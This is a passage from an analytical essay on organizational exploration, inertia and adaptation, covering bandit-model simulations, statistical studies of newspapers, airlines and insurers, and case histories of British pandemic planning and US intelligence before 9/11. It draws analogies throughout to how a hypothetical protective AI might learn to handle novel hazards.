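Against a single rival, a higher average always helps and the variance makes no difference. With more rivals, finishing first increasingly depends on an exceptionally good result, so an organization can improve its average and still become less likely to win. Suppose ten organizations are identical, and training then raises one organization's average by 0.3 standard deviations and halves its standard deviation. Its chance of finishing first falls from 10% to about 6%, while its chance of finishing last falls from 10% to less than 1%.

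People would judge a protective AI mainly by its worst performance, so it is more like an organization trying to avoid finishing last. On this model, it benefits from the reliability that practice brings. March expected that more data and more detailed analysis would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. That could be a drawback in a contest for first place, but few people would mind it in a protective AI.

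However, a protector has to meet an absolute standard, so variance has a different effect when the hazard is new. Suppose a protector fails whenever its performance falls below −2. A steady protector and an erratic one both average 0 against known hazards, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The erratic one fails in about 2.3% of incidents, and the steady one in about one in 30,000. If a novel hazard lowers both averages to −3, the erratic protector still succeeds about 16% of the time, but the steady one succeeds only 2.3% of the time. The low variance that helped against known hazards hurts once the usual method is no longer good enough. In this example, the steady protector does worse against the new hazard only because its performance rarely strays far from its average, not because practice has lowered that average.

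### When the best choice keeps changing

March tested only one rate of change, so his result doesn't show how the best amount of exploration varies with turbulence. Posen and Levinthal found that more turbulence can call for less exploration.

Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 organizations, divided equally among five search strategies. Each organization faces a bandit problem with ten options and chooses for 500 rounds. Each option has its own probability of success, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A success earns one point and a failure loses one. The organization begins by believing that every option succeeds half the time, then judges each option by its average result so far.

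The strategies differ in a number, τ, that sets how closely choices follow beliefs. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power 10*q*/τ, where *q* is the success rate the organization believes the option has. For example, if it believes that one option succeeds 80% of the time and two others succeed 70% of the time, it picks the 80% option about 97% of the time with τ at 0.25, 79% with τ at 0.5, and 58% with τ at 1. As τ approaches zero, it always picks the apparent best.

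In a stable world, organizations that explored moderately (τ = 0.5) did best, earning about 280 points on average, or success in 78% of rounds. Those with τ = 1 knew more about the ten options but switched roughly every second round, so they made poor use of that knowledge. By round 500, organizations that always picked the apparent best option were choosing the actual best one only 39% of the time. In a variant where the organization instead chose at random in one round out of ten, the figure was 63%.

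Posen and Levinthal then added shocks. They varied the probability of a shock in each round from 0.5% to 32%, and each shock gave every option a 50% chance of getting a new success rate. As shocks became more common, the best value of τ rose slightly while they were still very rare and then fell, so over most of the range the best strategy was to explore less as turbulence increased.

This happens because change reduces the value of new knowledge as well as old. With shocks in 0.5% of rounds, an option keeps the same success rate for 400 rounds on average, so a discovery has plenty of time to make up for the trials spent finding it. At 8% the average is 25 rounds. At 32% it is about six, so an organization that needs ten trials to judge an option will usually finish after the option's success rate has changed.

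The organizations also switched between options more often without any change of strategy. After shocks, they rated their old favourites lower and saw less difference between the options, so the same τ produced more switching. At a shock rate of 8%, the variance of their beliefs was nearly a third lower than in a stable world. An organization that decides to explore more because the world has become turbulent may therefore overlook that it is already exploring more.

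The opposite happened when shocks tended to improve every option. Organizations saw their preferred option doing better, gave it the credit, and explored too little to discover that the others had improved too. Similarly, if the world became safer for reasons unrelated to a guardian, the guardian might grow more confident in its own methods.

Posen and Levinthal illustrate their main result with General Motors, which moved resources into the electric Volt when oil prices rose after 2007. By the time the Volt reached the market in 2010, oil had become too cheap for the car to be profitable. Ford had put more of its effort into refining petrol engines and existing models. One pair of firms is weak evidence, and Posen and Levinthal acknowledge that later rises in fuel prices might yet justify General Motors' investment.

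### Forgetting old results

LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014), in *Pack Light on the Move*, argued that this model puts its learners at a disadvantage. An organization that judges an option by its average result over its whole history gives old results the same weight as new ones, even if a shock has made the old ones irrelevant. Suppose an option has succeeded in 80 of 100 tries and a shock then cuts its true success rate to 20%. The average will take about another 100 tries to fall to 50%.

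When they reran the simulation for 5,000 rounds instead of 500, the original learner did very badly. With τ at 0.5, it averaged 0.61 points per round in a stable world, but only about 0.2 when shocks came in 0.5% of rounds and almost nothing when they came in 32%. The longer runs also show how far success can narrow search. In a stable world, learners with τ close to zero had tried 89% of the options fewer than fifteen times after 500 rounds, and the figure was still 89% after 5,000.

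LiCalzi and Marchiori gave the organization a simple way to forget. Once an option has at least thirty tries on record, the organization compares the success rates in the earlier and later halves of that record. It discards the earlier half with a probability equal to the difference between the two rates, so if the rate falls from 80% to 30%, it discards the earlier half 50% of the time. In a fuller version, each time the organization discards evidence, it also drops its opinion of any option it has not tried since the previous discard. This gives another chance to options that were once bad but may have improved.

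Both versions consistently outperformed the original whenever there was turbulence, and the fuller version did best in the long run. In a stable world, they did roughly as well as the original with less random exploration. Over 5,000 rounds without shocks, the best τ was 0.48 for the original learner and 0.24 for the fuller version.

Forgetting therefore served some of the purpose that exploration alone served in Posen and Levinthal's model, much as turnover did in March's. But it did not restore the simple rule that turbulence calls for more exploration. In the long runs, the best τ fell as shocks became more frequent, and the slight initial rise that Posen and Levinthal had reported disappeared once there was any turbulence.

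Forgetting can do harm when results are noisy. Even if an option has a constant success rate of 80%, the two halves of a thirty-try record will differ by about twelve percentage points on average through luck alone, so the rule has about a 12% chance of throwing away good evidence. *Cautious Exploitation* makes the general point that, when feedback is noisy, adapting well also requires being able to persist with options that really are good.

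A fire service could use the same method to notice that water was becoming less effective on house fires. But the service would get no warning about sodium before the first sodium fire, because its results on house fires would not have changed.

### Which kinds of change reward staying put

Stieglitz and colleagues found that frequent changes of direction favour inert organizations. They also found that exploration does better when the environment varies more widely, when it follows a persistent trend, or when large shifts are rare.

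Many of the novel hazards a guardian might face would presumably be large and rare, the kind of change that favours exploration. A steady stream of slightly different cyberattacks would be closer to the kind that favours inertia, and a guardian might do better to keep one dependable defence than to redesign its defences after every attack. But it could face both kinds of change at once, and the cyberattacks would supply nearly all of its experience. If it adjusted its rate of exploration to suit the attacks, it would explore too little for the large, rare hazards.

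Stieglitz and colleagues also found that the best performers in changing environments are generally more inert than less successful organizations. A guardian that imitated the most successful organizations might therefore learn to explore less, even if exploration would help it deal with its own hazards.

### Does March's model call for a balance?

March wrote that organizations need an appropriate balance between exploration and exploitation. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, pointed out that his simulation results on mixed groups do not show such a balance, although readers often assume that the simulation found one. In those results, a larger share of slow learners, which represents more exploration, always leads to more knowledge, so no intermediate mix is best.

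This objection is correct about learning rates, but it does not address the finding in March's article that moderate turnover improves the code's knowledge when members learn fast from the code. Chanda and colleagues left turnover out of their study.

They rebuilt March's model from his written description and ran each setting 10,000 times. When members started with March's random beliefs, they got the same pattern he had. They then made the members slightly worse informed by overwriting a random 15% of each member's beliefs with wrong answers, and the pattern reversed. Groups of mostly slow learners ended with about 17% of the code correct, while groups of mostly fast learners reached about 35%.

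Such a small change has a large effect because the code follows a majority. In March's version, an average member begins with a third of the answers right, a third wrong and no opinion on the rest. After the overwriting, about 28% are right and 43% are wrong, so most members with an opinion on a question are mistaken and a vote among them will usually give the wrong answer. By the end of the second round, the code was wrong on 84% of the questions and right on 7%. Slow learners then did worse because they were exposed to this bad code for longer before everyone agreed, and it gradually replaced their initial correct beliefs.

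This matters for a guardian because most of what the guardian's members or components believe about a novel hazard could be wrong. Keeping a variety of opinions helps if the right ones have a reasonable chance of being adopted. If most of the opinions are mistaken in the same way, combining them can make things worse. Both results in the altered model are below the 50% that coin tosses would give, so changing the mixture of fast and slow learners would be a poor remedy. The simulated organizations would gain far more from checking their beliefs against reality, which the model does not allow.

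Chanda and colleagues also disagree with Posen and Levinthal about turbulence. With March's starting beliefs, more exploration did better at every rate of change they tried. They attribute the difference to the bandit model's single decision-maker, which cannot draw on knowledge scattered among many members. However, their runs with turbulence lasted only twenty rounds, and they note that over longer periods no mixture did much better than acting at random. This agrees with March's finding that an organization in a changing world needs a continuing source of new beliefs, since slow learning can make the original variety last longer but cannot replace what is lost.

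When Chanda and colleagues later obtained March's program, they found steps in it that his article does not mention. They judged that these steps conflicted with his theory and accounted for only minor differences in the numbers, so his main results still hold. In *Replicating agent-based models*, Chanda and Miller (2019) argue that publishing a program is not enough to validate a model. Someone also has to rebuild the model without looking at the original program, because otherwise a mismatch between the program and the published description can go unnoticed.

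### Thirty questions and ten options

All these simulations depend on numbers that nobody has measured for a real organization, let alone for a guardian. A fire service does not know its *p*₁, or whether one round of the model corresponds to a week or a year. A different shock rate can turn advice to explore more into advice to explore less, and so can a modest change in members' initial beliefs in March's model. A simulation can therefore prove that learning from success is enough to narrow search without showing how often it does so, or how much a particular organization should explore.

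The models also leave out most of what makes a hazard novel. In March's simulation, the answers change to the same thirty questions. In the bandit simulations, the organization always chooses among ten known options, though each may become better or worse. A fire service in either model might learn that water no longer works on some familiar kind of fire, but it would never meet a danger that was missing from its list of questions or one for which every available procedure was useless.

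Failure also does little damage in these simulations. A bad choice in the bandit model loses one point, which the next success wins back. Posen and Levinthal tested a version in which an organization closes down once its points fall below zero, and their results held. But in that version, only a long run of small losses can ruin an organization with a reserve of points, and it can learn from each loss, whereas the first failure against a catastrophic hazard might leave nobody to learn from it.

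## Statistical studies: what happens to organizations that change

Researchers can use population studies to estimate some of the quantities they have to assume in simulations. They choose an industry, find every organization that belonged to it over several decades, and record when each one opened, made any important changes, and closed. They can then estimate how much an organization's failure rate rises or falls after a change.

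The data have to include organizations that closed. A researcher who asked only today's fire services about past reorganizations would miss any service that reorganized and then closed.

### Process and content

A reorganization can affect survival in two ways. The *process* effect is the disruption that comes with any large change, good or bad. The *content* effect comes from having the new arrangement instead of the old one. For example, one fire service might reorganize around chemical fires just before a chemical works opens nearby, while another reorganizes around aircraft fires in a town that never gets an airport. Retraining crews disrupts both services to a similar degree, but the first ends up better suited to its town and the second worse.

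Time helps to separate the two effects, because disruption should fade as people learn their new jobs, while a better or worse arrangement stays better or worse. A simple version of the statistical model is:

log(failure rate) = baseline + β₁ × (has changed) + β₂ × (years since the change)

The baseline depends on things like the organization's age and size. If β₁ is 1.1, the failure rate triples at the moment of change, because *e* to the power 1.1 is about 3. If β₂ is −0.22, the rate then takes five years to return to its old level. A rate that stayed high for twenty years would suggest the new arrangement was a mistake.

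Some studies record only how many times an organization has changed, which blends the two effects. In the earlier example, the service's yearly chance of failure jumps from 2% to 10% after a change, returns to 2% over the next four years and then settles at 1%. A researcher who followed many such services for twenty years after the change would find an average failure rate of about 2.6% a year, against 2% for services that never changed. That small difference would hide the fivefold increase in risk in the first year and the halving of risk in the later years.

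### Newspapers, airlines and savings associations

*Resetting The Clock* (1993), a study of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years, found that a newspaper's failure rate jumped immediately after a change and then declined. This pattern fits Hannan and Freeman's argument that changing an organization's core brings back the liability of newness. A newspaper that had just changed was also more likely to make another change of the same type, though this tendency also faded over time. The effects depended partly on when in a newspaper's life the change came.

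Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, found no such danger among 136 US airlines between 1962 and 1985. Airlines seemed likely to show inertia because their passengers and regulators demand reliability. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle service, and in June 1961 provided an extra aircraft for a single passenger.

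Kelly and Amburgey tracked four kinds of strategic change among airlines: going from one kind of load, such as passengers, to several; going back to one; diversifying by buying other businesses; and selling those businesses off. None had a statistically significant effect on the failure rate, where failure meant closing down or being absorbed by a new parent company.

This is weaker evidence that change is safe than it may seem, because the sample contained only 62 failures. If the published coefficients are ordinary effects on the logarithm of the failure rate, each round of selling businesses was associated with a doubling of that rate, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 30% to a sixfold rise. Diversifying was associated with a 40% fall, with an interval from a 74% fall to a 39% rise. The airline data are therefore compatible with a serious danger and, for some changes,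 with a large benefit.

Kelly and Amburgey also used a running total of past changes, so a change made fifteen years ago counted as much as one made last week. If disruption fades among airlines as it did among newspapers, this method would tend to miss it. They suggested a different explanation, that organizations which have changed many times may develop routines for changing.

They also reviewed two earlier studies with mixed results. In a study of voluntary organizations by Singh, House and Tucker, changes in service area and sponsorship raised the failure rate, but changes in goals and structure did not. In Haveman's 1990 study of California savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised the failure rate and five had no detectable effect.

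With the airlines included, five of the sixteen kinds of core change in these studies were associated with a higher failure rate. If change never affected failure, chance would usually produce about one such result, so some changes probably are dangerous. But the list of core features is a poor predictor of which ones. Hannan and Freeman put goals at the top of that list, yet the voluntary organizations that changed their goals had no detectable extra risk of failure, while those that changed the area they served did. The cascade model would attribute this difference to the number of further changes each one set off. Kelly and Amburgey could not test that explanation for airlines because they had no data on the airlines' complexity or on how long their changes took.

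### Whether organizations respond at all

In October 1978 the United States ended forty years of federal control over which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Airlines then became less likely to diversify or sell businesses, and they changed their mix of loads no more often than before. Kelly and Amburgey had expected them to change strategy more often.

Kelly and Amburgey thought that the new opportunities in flying had drawn money away from other ventures. That fits the fall in diversification but not the fall in sales of existing businesses, since selling businesses would have been an obvious way to raise the money. But the data included only ten such sales or groups of sales, so that fall may not mean much.

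Kelly and Amburgey counted the airlines' lack of response as evidence against inertia theory, reasoning that the theory predicts more organizational change when the environment changes. This is an odd reading, because inertia is relative to change in the environment, and airlines that kept their old strategies through such an upheaval therefore look inert. Kelly and Amburgey came close to saying this themselves by proposing that inertia is high when organizations continue past trends despite a change in their environment.

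Either conclusion depends on which changes the researchers counted. After deregulation, airlines replaced linear routes with networks built around hubs and introduced complicated fares, frequent-flyer programmes and lower pay scales for new staff. The study recorded none of these changes, so an airline that rebuilt its whole route network but still carried only passengers would appear in the data as unchanged.

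The industry also changed as airlines entered and left it. The number of new airlines and the number of failures both rose sharply after 1978, although the failure rate did not. This is roughly what the replacement thesis predicts.

Elsewhere, the response to outside change varied. Voluntary organizations in Toronto were more likely to make core changes during two periods of legislative change, while day-care centres in the same city were less likely to make them when borrowing costs rose for small businesses. This may be because new laws can oblige an organization to change, whereas expensive credit makes change harder to pay for.

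*Assessing organizational fitness on a dynamic landscape* (Ruef, 1997) tested relative inertia more directly, by examining whether California hospitals adjusted their services in step with the competition around them from 1980 to 1990. It used a version of the Jaccard coefficient, which in its basic form is the number of services two hospitals share divided by the number that at least one of them offers. If one hospital offers eight services, another offers six, and they share four, the coefficient is 4/10, or 0.4. Few hospitals overcame inertia in adapting their services, and their ability to reposition fell markedly as the number of competing providers around them rose.

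Worley, Cummings and Mobley (2000), in *The Dynamics of Strategic Change in Hospitals*, also studied California hospitals. They compared 1986–87 with 1991–92 and found that the hospitals had made substantive changes in their strategies for managed care, in which insurers hold down costs by controlling which treatments and providers they pay for. They attributed the change mainly to earlier commitment, with the hospitals that had already gone furthest into managed care going further still. The two studies can both be right, because a hospital can change a great deal in this way and still fail to keep up with a market that is moving in another direction.

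Kelly and Amburgey called the same tendency momentum. They estimated that each earlier change of a given kind made another of that kind at least eight times as likely. Some of this probably reflects lasting differences between airlines, since an airline prone to change will have made many changes already and will go on to make more. Some of it also comes from reversals, since an airline that has gone from carrying one kind of load to several can do so again only after going back to one.

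Momentum makes it hard to judge a guardian's rigidity by counting how often it updates its methods. A guardian could revise its cyberdefences every week and still be changing only in the direction where it was already strong.

The clearest evidence against the theory comes from colleges and universities. Hannan and Freeman had themselves used higher education as an example of a core that resists change. But Zajac and Kraatz (1993), in *A Diametric Forces Model of Strategic Change*, found in two decades of data that these institutions restructured often, that changing conditions predicted the restructuring, and that it improved performance. Arguing that the institutions changed only their periphery would again require defining the core in advance.

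### Age and size

Three of these populations allow a comparison of how age and size affect the chance of a core change.

| Population | Period | Older organizations | Larger organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 voluntary organizations, Toronto | 1970–82 | More likely to change | More likely to change |
| 756 day-care centres, Toronto | 1971–89 | More likely to change | More likely to make one kind of change, less likely to make another |
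| 136 airlines, United States | 1962–85 | Less likely to make two of four kinds of change | Less likely to make one of four kinds of change |

The theory predicts "less likely" throughout the last two columns, and only the airline results come close to that. Kelly and Amburgey pointed out that voluntary social service organizations and day-care centres were fairly new types of organization, whereas the oldest airline in their records dated from 1926. Age might therefore increase inertia only after several decades, but three populations are far too few to establish that.

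*Organizational Size and Change* (Haveman, 1993) gives good reasons to expect that size could either hinder or help change, then tests them on savings and loan associations after deregulation. A large organization may change less because it is more bureaucratic and better insulated from outside pressure. But it may also have spare resources, market power and a decentralized structure, all of which make change easier.

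The evidence that size protects against failure is clearer, at least for airlines. Kelly and Amburgey estimated that an airline with ten times the assets of another had a failure rate about a third lower. They detected no effect of age after controlling for size.

Growth in size can easily make age look protective. Suppose an airline's assets grow tenfold over twenty years, and each year of age alone raises its failure rate by 1%. Growth cuts the rate by a third and age raises it by 22%, so the rate ends up about 18% lower. A study that ignored size would conclude that organizations become safer as they age, even though ageing harms them in this example. This may partly explain why studies of age and failure disagree.

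Size is probably a more useful comparison for a guardian than age. Large reserves might keep it running for a long time whether or not it adapted well, so its survival would be weak evidence of its ability to change.

### Exploration when the rules change

Some researchers have compared how much organizations explore with how well they perform, rather than with whether they survive. *Driving Performance via Exploration in Changing Environments* (Marino, Aversa and colleagues, 2015) studied thirty years of Formula One racing. The sport's governing body issues new technical rules every year, some of which require small adjustments and some a fundamental redesign. The researchers coded the blueprints of more than 300 cars and compared them with the rules and the race results.

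They found that exploration helped a team up to a point and then hurt it. The more radical the change in the rules, the less exploration it took to reach that point. They attribute this to the need for a new component to work with all the others. A better gearbox can make a car slower if it doesn't suit the rear suspension, and a mismatch is more likely when other engineers are redesigning the suspension at the same time. After a small rule change, most of the car stays the same, so a team can more safely try adventurous designs for a few parts.

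This complicates the finding of Stieglitz and colleagues that large, rare shifts favour exploration. In a bandit model, trying one option does not affect the others, whereas the parts of a racing car depend on each other. How much a guardian should experiment after a large shock may therefore depend on how tightly its components are connected, which also determines the length of a cascade in Hannan and colleagues' model.

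A racing team also differs from a guardian in that it can read the new rules before it starts designing, so it explores only to find a good car. A guardian facing a new hazard would first have to find out what the hazard was, even if it redesigned less.

*Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation* (Luger, Raisch and Schimmer, 2018) studied global insurers from 1999 to 2014. They are unusually relevant because one of the shocks they faced was a novel hazard in much the sense used here. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers did not regard terrorism as a major risk, so their policies did not exclude it. Afterwards they had to develop terrorism insurance and new ways of modelling catastrophes.

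Luger and colleagues studied 57 of the 81 firms in a stock index of insurers, leaving out brokers and firms with too little data. They used software to count words associated with exploration and exploitation in 34,853 press releases. If *x* is the share of these words that concern exploration, a firm's balance is *x* × (1 − *x*), which is zero for a one-sided firm and 0.25 for an evenly divided one. A firm with 20% of its counted words on exploration scores 0.16.

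They treated 1999–2005 as a period of discontinuous change, because of the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and 2006–2014 as a period of gradual change. Firms that maintained a balance earned lower returns on equity in the first period and higher returns in the second. The effects were small. Moving from a one-sided mix to an even one was associated with quarterly returns about 0.4 percentage points lower in the first period and 0.4 points higher in the second, against an average of 3.1%. A more typical difference in balance between firms was associated with a difference of only about 0.1 points.

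The division into periods is debatable because the period classed as gradual includes the 2008 financial crisis. Luger and colleagues also ran a test without this division, measuring change by the volatility of industry sales, and again found that balance helped less when conditions were more volatile. Counting words in press releases is a rough measure of exploration, but two insurance specialists coded 1,000 of the releases by hand, and their results agreed reasonably well with the software's.

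Even if the result is right, it is of limited use to a guardian, because the balance score is the same for a firm with 80% exploration words as for one with 80% exploitation words. The study can suggest that an even mix did badly after a shock, but not whether the firms should have explored more or less.

Luger and colleagues also reported that balance reinforces itself, because firms with a more even mix changed it less in the next quarter. Compared with a one-sided mix, an even mix was associated with a smaller change, by about half of the average quarterly change. They attributed this to managers defending a strategy that had taken years to build. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a firm with an exploration share of 50% can move by at most 50 points, while a firm at 0% can move by 100. A firm that reached 0% through a chance run of press releases will also probably move back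 towards its usual level.

The tendency to stay put was stronger in firms that had more spare cash or passed more of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Both cushion a firm against bad results, which weakens the signal that something needs to change. A guardian with large reserves might likewise absorb several small failures of an unfamiliar kind before it looked for a new method.

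### Troubled organizations change more

In all these studies, the organizations chose whether to change, and organizations in trouble have more reason to. This alone can make change look dangerous. Suppose 200 of an industry's 1,000 firms are in trouble and have a 10% chance of failing each year, while the other 800 have a 2% chance. Half of the troubled firms reorganize, but only a tenth of the healthy ones do, and reorganizing does not affect any firm's chance of failing. In the following year, 6.4% of the firms that reorganized will fail, compared with 3% of the others.

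In the example, the failure rate of the group that reorganized also declines over time, to 4.8% after ten years, because the troubled firms fail faster and leave a growing share of healthy ones. Sorting could therefore explain part of a jump followed by a decline, as among the Finnish newspapers. An immediate jump is still easier to explain by disruption if the newspapers' prospects had not been worsening before they changed.

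The bias can also make restructuring look better than it is, if only institutions with spare money can afford to restructure. That possibility is a reason for caution about the result for higher education.

Outside shocks only partly solve this problem. Deregulation reached every airline on the same day, and the Formula One rules apply to every team, so neither shock resulted from one organization's troubles. But each airline and each team decided how to respond. Luger and colleagues tried to address this by removing the part of a firm's balance that its earlier performance could predict, and their results held. This method does not remove other differences between firms, such as the quality of their managers.

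Missing records are another difficulty. Kelly and Amburgey had to leave out 42 of the industry's 178 airlines because they lacked data on size. Their observations also began in 1962, when the weakest of the early airlines had presumably already gone. If short-lived airlines kept the poorest records, the study would understate how often airlines fail and could miss the changes that made them fail.

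The prediction that core change brings a temporary danger has reasonable support, mostly from one very long study of newspapers, but only some changes seem to carry this danger. The prediction that older and larger organizations change less has failed about as often as it has succeeded. Evidence from California hospitals supports the idea of relative inertia, and evidence from airlines may support it too, but the results for higher education count against any general claim that organizations cannot restructure successfully.

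The kinds of organizations studied limit how far these findings apply to a protective AI. Newspapers, airlines, hospitals and colleges mostly faced new competitors, new laws and new demand. Only the insurers clearly faced a type of hazard they had not prepared for, and their return on equity measures the effect on shareholders, not how well the insurers had protected anyone.

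## Case histories: organizations that met an unfamiliar threat

Health departments and intelligence agencies resemble a guardian more closely than newspapers or airlines do, because their job is to protect people. But they are harder to study statistically, since there are few of them, they seldom face a catastrophe, and they rarely close. Case histories can at least show what people inside such an organization knew and what they tried to change. The staff may have missed the new threat, noticed it but had no suitable plan, or had a plan that nobody had the authority to carry out.

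### British plans for an influenza pandemic

Before 2020, Britain had an excellent reputation for pandemic planning. In October 2019 the first Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for outbreaks, ranked the United Kingdom second with 77.9 points out of 100, behind the United States with 83.5. The average was slightly over 40, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that even as the pandemic began, England's deputy chief medical officer called the country an "international exemplar".

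Most of the UK's pandemic planning concerned influenza. From 2005 onwards, officials consistently ranked pandemic flu as the country's most serious civil emergency risk, with good reason, since flu had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century. But the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. By June 2023, officials had recorded over 225,000 British deaths involving Covid-19. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

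Planners had also considered diseases other than flu. Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS, which spread from China in 2002–03, and MERS, which doctors first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012. The 2019 national risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people, a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 and an outbreak of a new non-flu disease that killed 200. The health department had based the second scenario on SARS, although its expert committee had warned in 2013 that nobody could yet estimate how large such an outbreak might be. Neither scenario described a new non-flu disease that spread as widely as flu.

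Planners had a different response for each scenario. They assumed that contact tracing, which means finding and isolating the people an infected person has met, would control the small outbreak. They designed the tracing system for a few hundred cases at most. England's new centres for dangerous airborne diseases routinely had eight beds between them. For flu, the government relied on a strategy from 2011, in which officials expected a new virus to spread whatever anyone did and aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 additional deaths in fifteen weeks.

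The health service had a useful tool against a new coronavirus, but planners had reserved it for small outbreaks, much as the dispatcher's card kept the fire service from using its dry powder. Hallett found that if officials had considered the two kinds of outbreak together, they could have had a testing and tracing system ready to expand.

Officials had several chances to notice this gap. In February 2016, an exercise called Alice simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. It produced twelve actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and those two remained unfinished. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic. Its organizers concluded that Britain's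 plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee agreed that more varied scenarios were needed, as was work on more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials set up a board to follow up on the exercise, but its work plan included neither item. The committee did not meet again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

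Civil servants described the UK's 2011 pandemic strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and nobody updated it before Covid-19. When the virus arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown, for which it had no guidelines. It still lacked the laboratories and trained contact tracers that a better plan would have called for years earlier, and it could not produce them quickly. A protective AI able to rewrite its procedures overnight might have the same difficulty if the new procedures needed equipment that it had never built.

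Lack of staff and money explains part of this. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that her office lacked the capacity to plan for many pandemic scenarios. The health department had paused its study of quarantine in East Asia as part of a "workload prioritisation exercise". Hospitals were already full every winter, and much of the population was in poor health, which would have raised the death toll under any plan. Hallett rejected some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had made a larger coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. But she accepted her experts' view that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale.

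Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that planning for flu was a smaller error than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. That explanation has little to do with the novelty of the threat. If he is right, the strategy would also have worked badly against severe flu, as the findings of Exercise Cygnus suggest. The 2009 flu pandemic had been mild, and Hallett thought it had given the British governments a false sense of security. Britain was rated highly for its preparedness for flu but had little practice against severe flu, so the case is weak evidence that practice itself leaves a protector worse off.

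### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had a major MERS outbreak in its hospitals in 2015 and quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards it created spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used them to find and isolate carriers of the Covid-19 virus. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS and could within a few days identify people who might have been exposed.

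The two places coped better than Britain mainly because they had practised on a hazard more like Covid-19, though they may also have been more flexible. Both had prepared for another dangerous coronavirus that spreads through the air. Unlike SARS, Covid-19 often infected people without causing symptoms, which made carriers harder to find, so their systems did cope with a moderate amount of novelty. A better test of flexibility would be a disease that spreads in another way, such as through mosquitoes or drinking water, where tracing people's contacts would help less.

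Britain had much of the same information. In June 2003, an exercise based on SARS produced observations about contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. Two years later, the Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS abroad without a vaccine. British officials recorded the lessons of other countries' outbreaks accurately but did not spend money on them. Britain itself had only one confirmed case of SARS and no deaths. This fits Levinthal and March's argument that organizations learn too little when they have few failures of their own.

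### American intelligence after the Cold War

For more than forty years, American intelligence agencies organized themselves around the Soviet Union. They had satellites and listening equipment well suited to counting Soviet warheads, and officers who knew how to recruit Soviet officials at cocktail parties. The FBI, the federal police agency, concentrated on solving crimes. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and over the next decade the terrorist group al Qaeda became a serious threat to Americans.

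In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) used government documents and interviews with seventy-five current and former officials to examine how the agencies responded. She found that the people in charge had recognized the danger. The director of central intelligence named terrorism as a significant threat in every annual assessment from 1994, and in February 2001 the director, George Tenet, ranked it first. Tenet had written in a December 1998 memo that "we are at war" with Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader. The FBI also made terrorism a top priority in 1998, yet only 6% of its staff were working on it when al Qaeda attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001.

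An agency can see a threat and still handle it by habit. In January 2000, the CIA watched a meeting of al Qaeda members in Malaysia. It learned the full name and passport number of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later became one of the September 11 hijackers, and discovered that he had a multiple-entry US visa. The CIA did not put him on the list of people to refuse entry until 23 August 2001, when he had already spent months in the country and taken flying lessons. During the Cold War, the agency had had little need to keep foreign terrorists out of the country, so it had no training programme or settled procedure for doing so. One employee later told investigators that he had not thought even the CIA's bin Laden unit was responsible for this work.

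To find out whether the agencies could have known what to fix, Zegart tracked the 340 intelligence recommendations made by twelve unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001. Before the attacks, the government fully carried out 35 of them, partly carried out 30, and took no action on 268, or 79%. The extent of action on the remaining seven was unclear. More than four fifths of the recommendations concerned four problems: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and using human sources. Later official investigations of the attacks identified the same weaknesses.

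Authority was the hardest thing to change. The director of central intelligence was supposed to coordinate more than a dozen agencies, but he controlled less than a fifth of their budget, and the secretary of defence controlled the rest. When George Tenet, as director, required officials to serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, every agency ignored him, including his own, the CIA. The FBI apparently never received his memo declaring war on al-Qaeda.

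Tenet and Louis Freeh, who headed the FBI until 2001, maintained that their agencies had responded well. The evidence partly supports them. The share of intelligence resources devoted to Soviet matters fell from 58% in 1980 to 13% in 1993, direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s, and in 1996 the agencies set up a special unit to track bin Laden. Zegart replied that change counts as adaptation only if it keeps pace with change outside the organization, which is essentially Hannan and Freeman's relative measure of inertia. The agencies moved a good deal of money, but their procedures and division of authority changed little.

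Her count has weaknesses. It counts a request for further study the same as a proposal to rebuild the CIA's spying service. Nine of the studies recommended putting more effort into human sources and one recommended less, so no government could have followed them all. A rate of 10% is also hard to judge without knowing how often governments carry out such recommendations in other fields. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged an earlier version of the argument in an exchange with her, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006). They called the failure to adapt "apparent" and said the core of her case was the agencies' inability to reorganize despite prominent calls for reform. The strength of such evidence depends on the quality of the proposed reforms, and some of the 268 may have deserved to be ignored.

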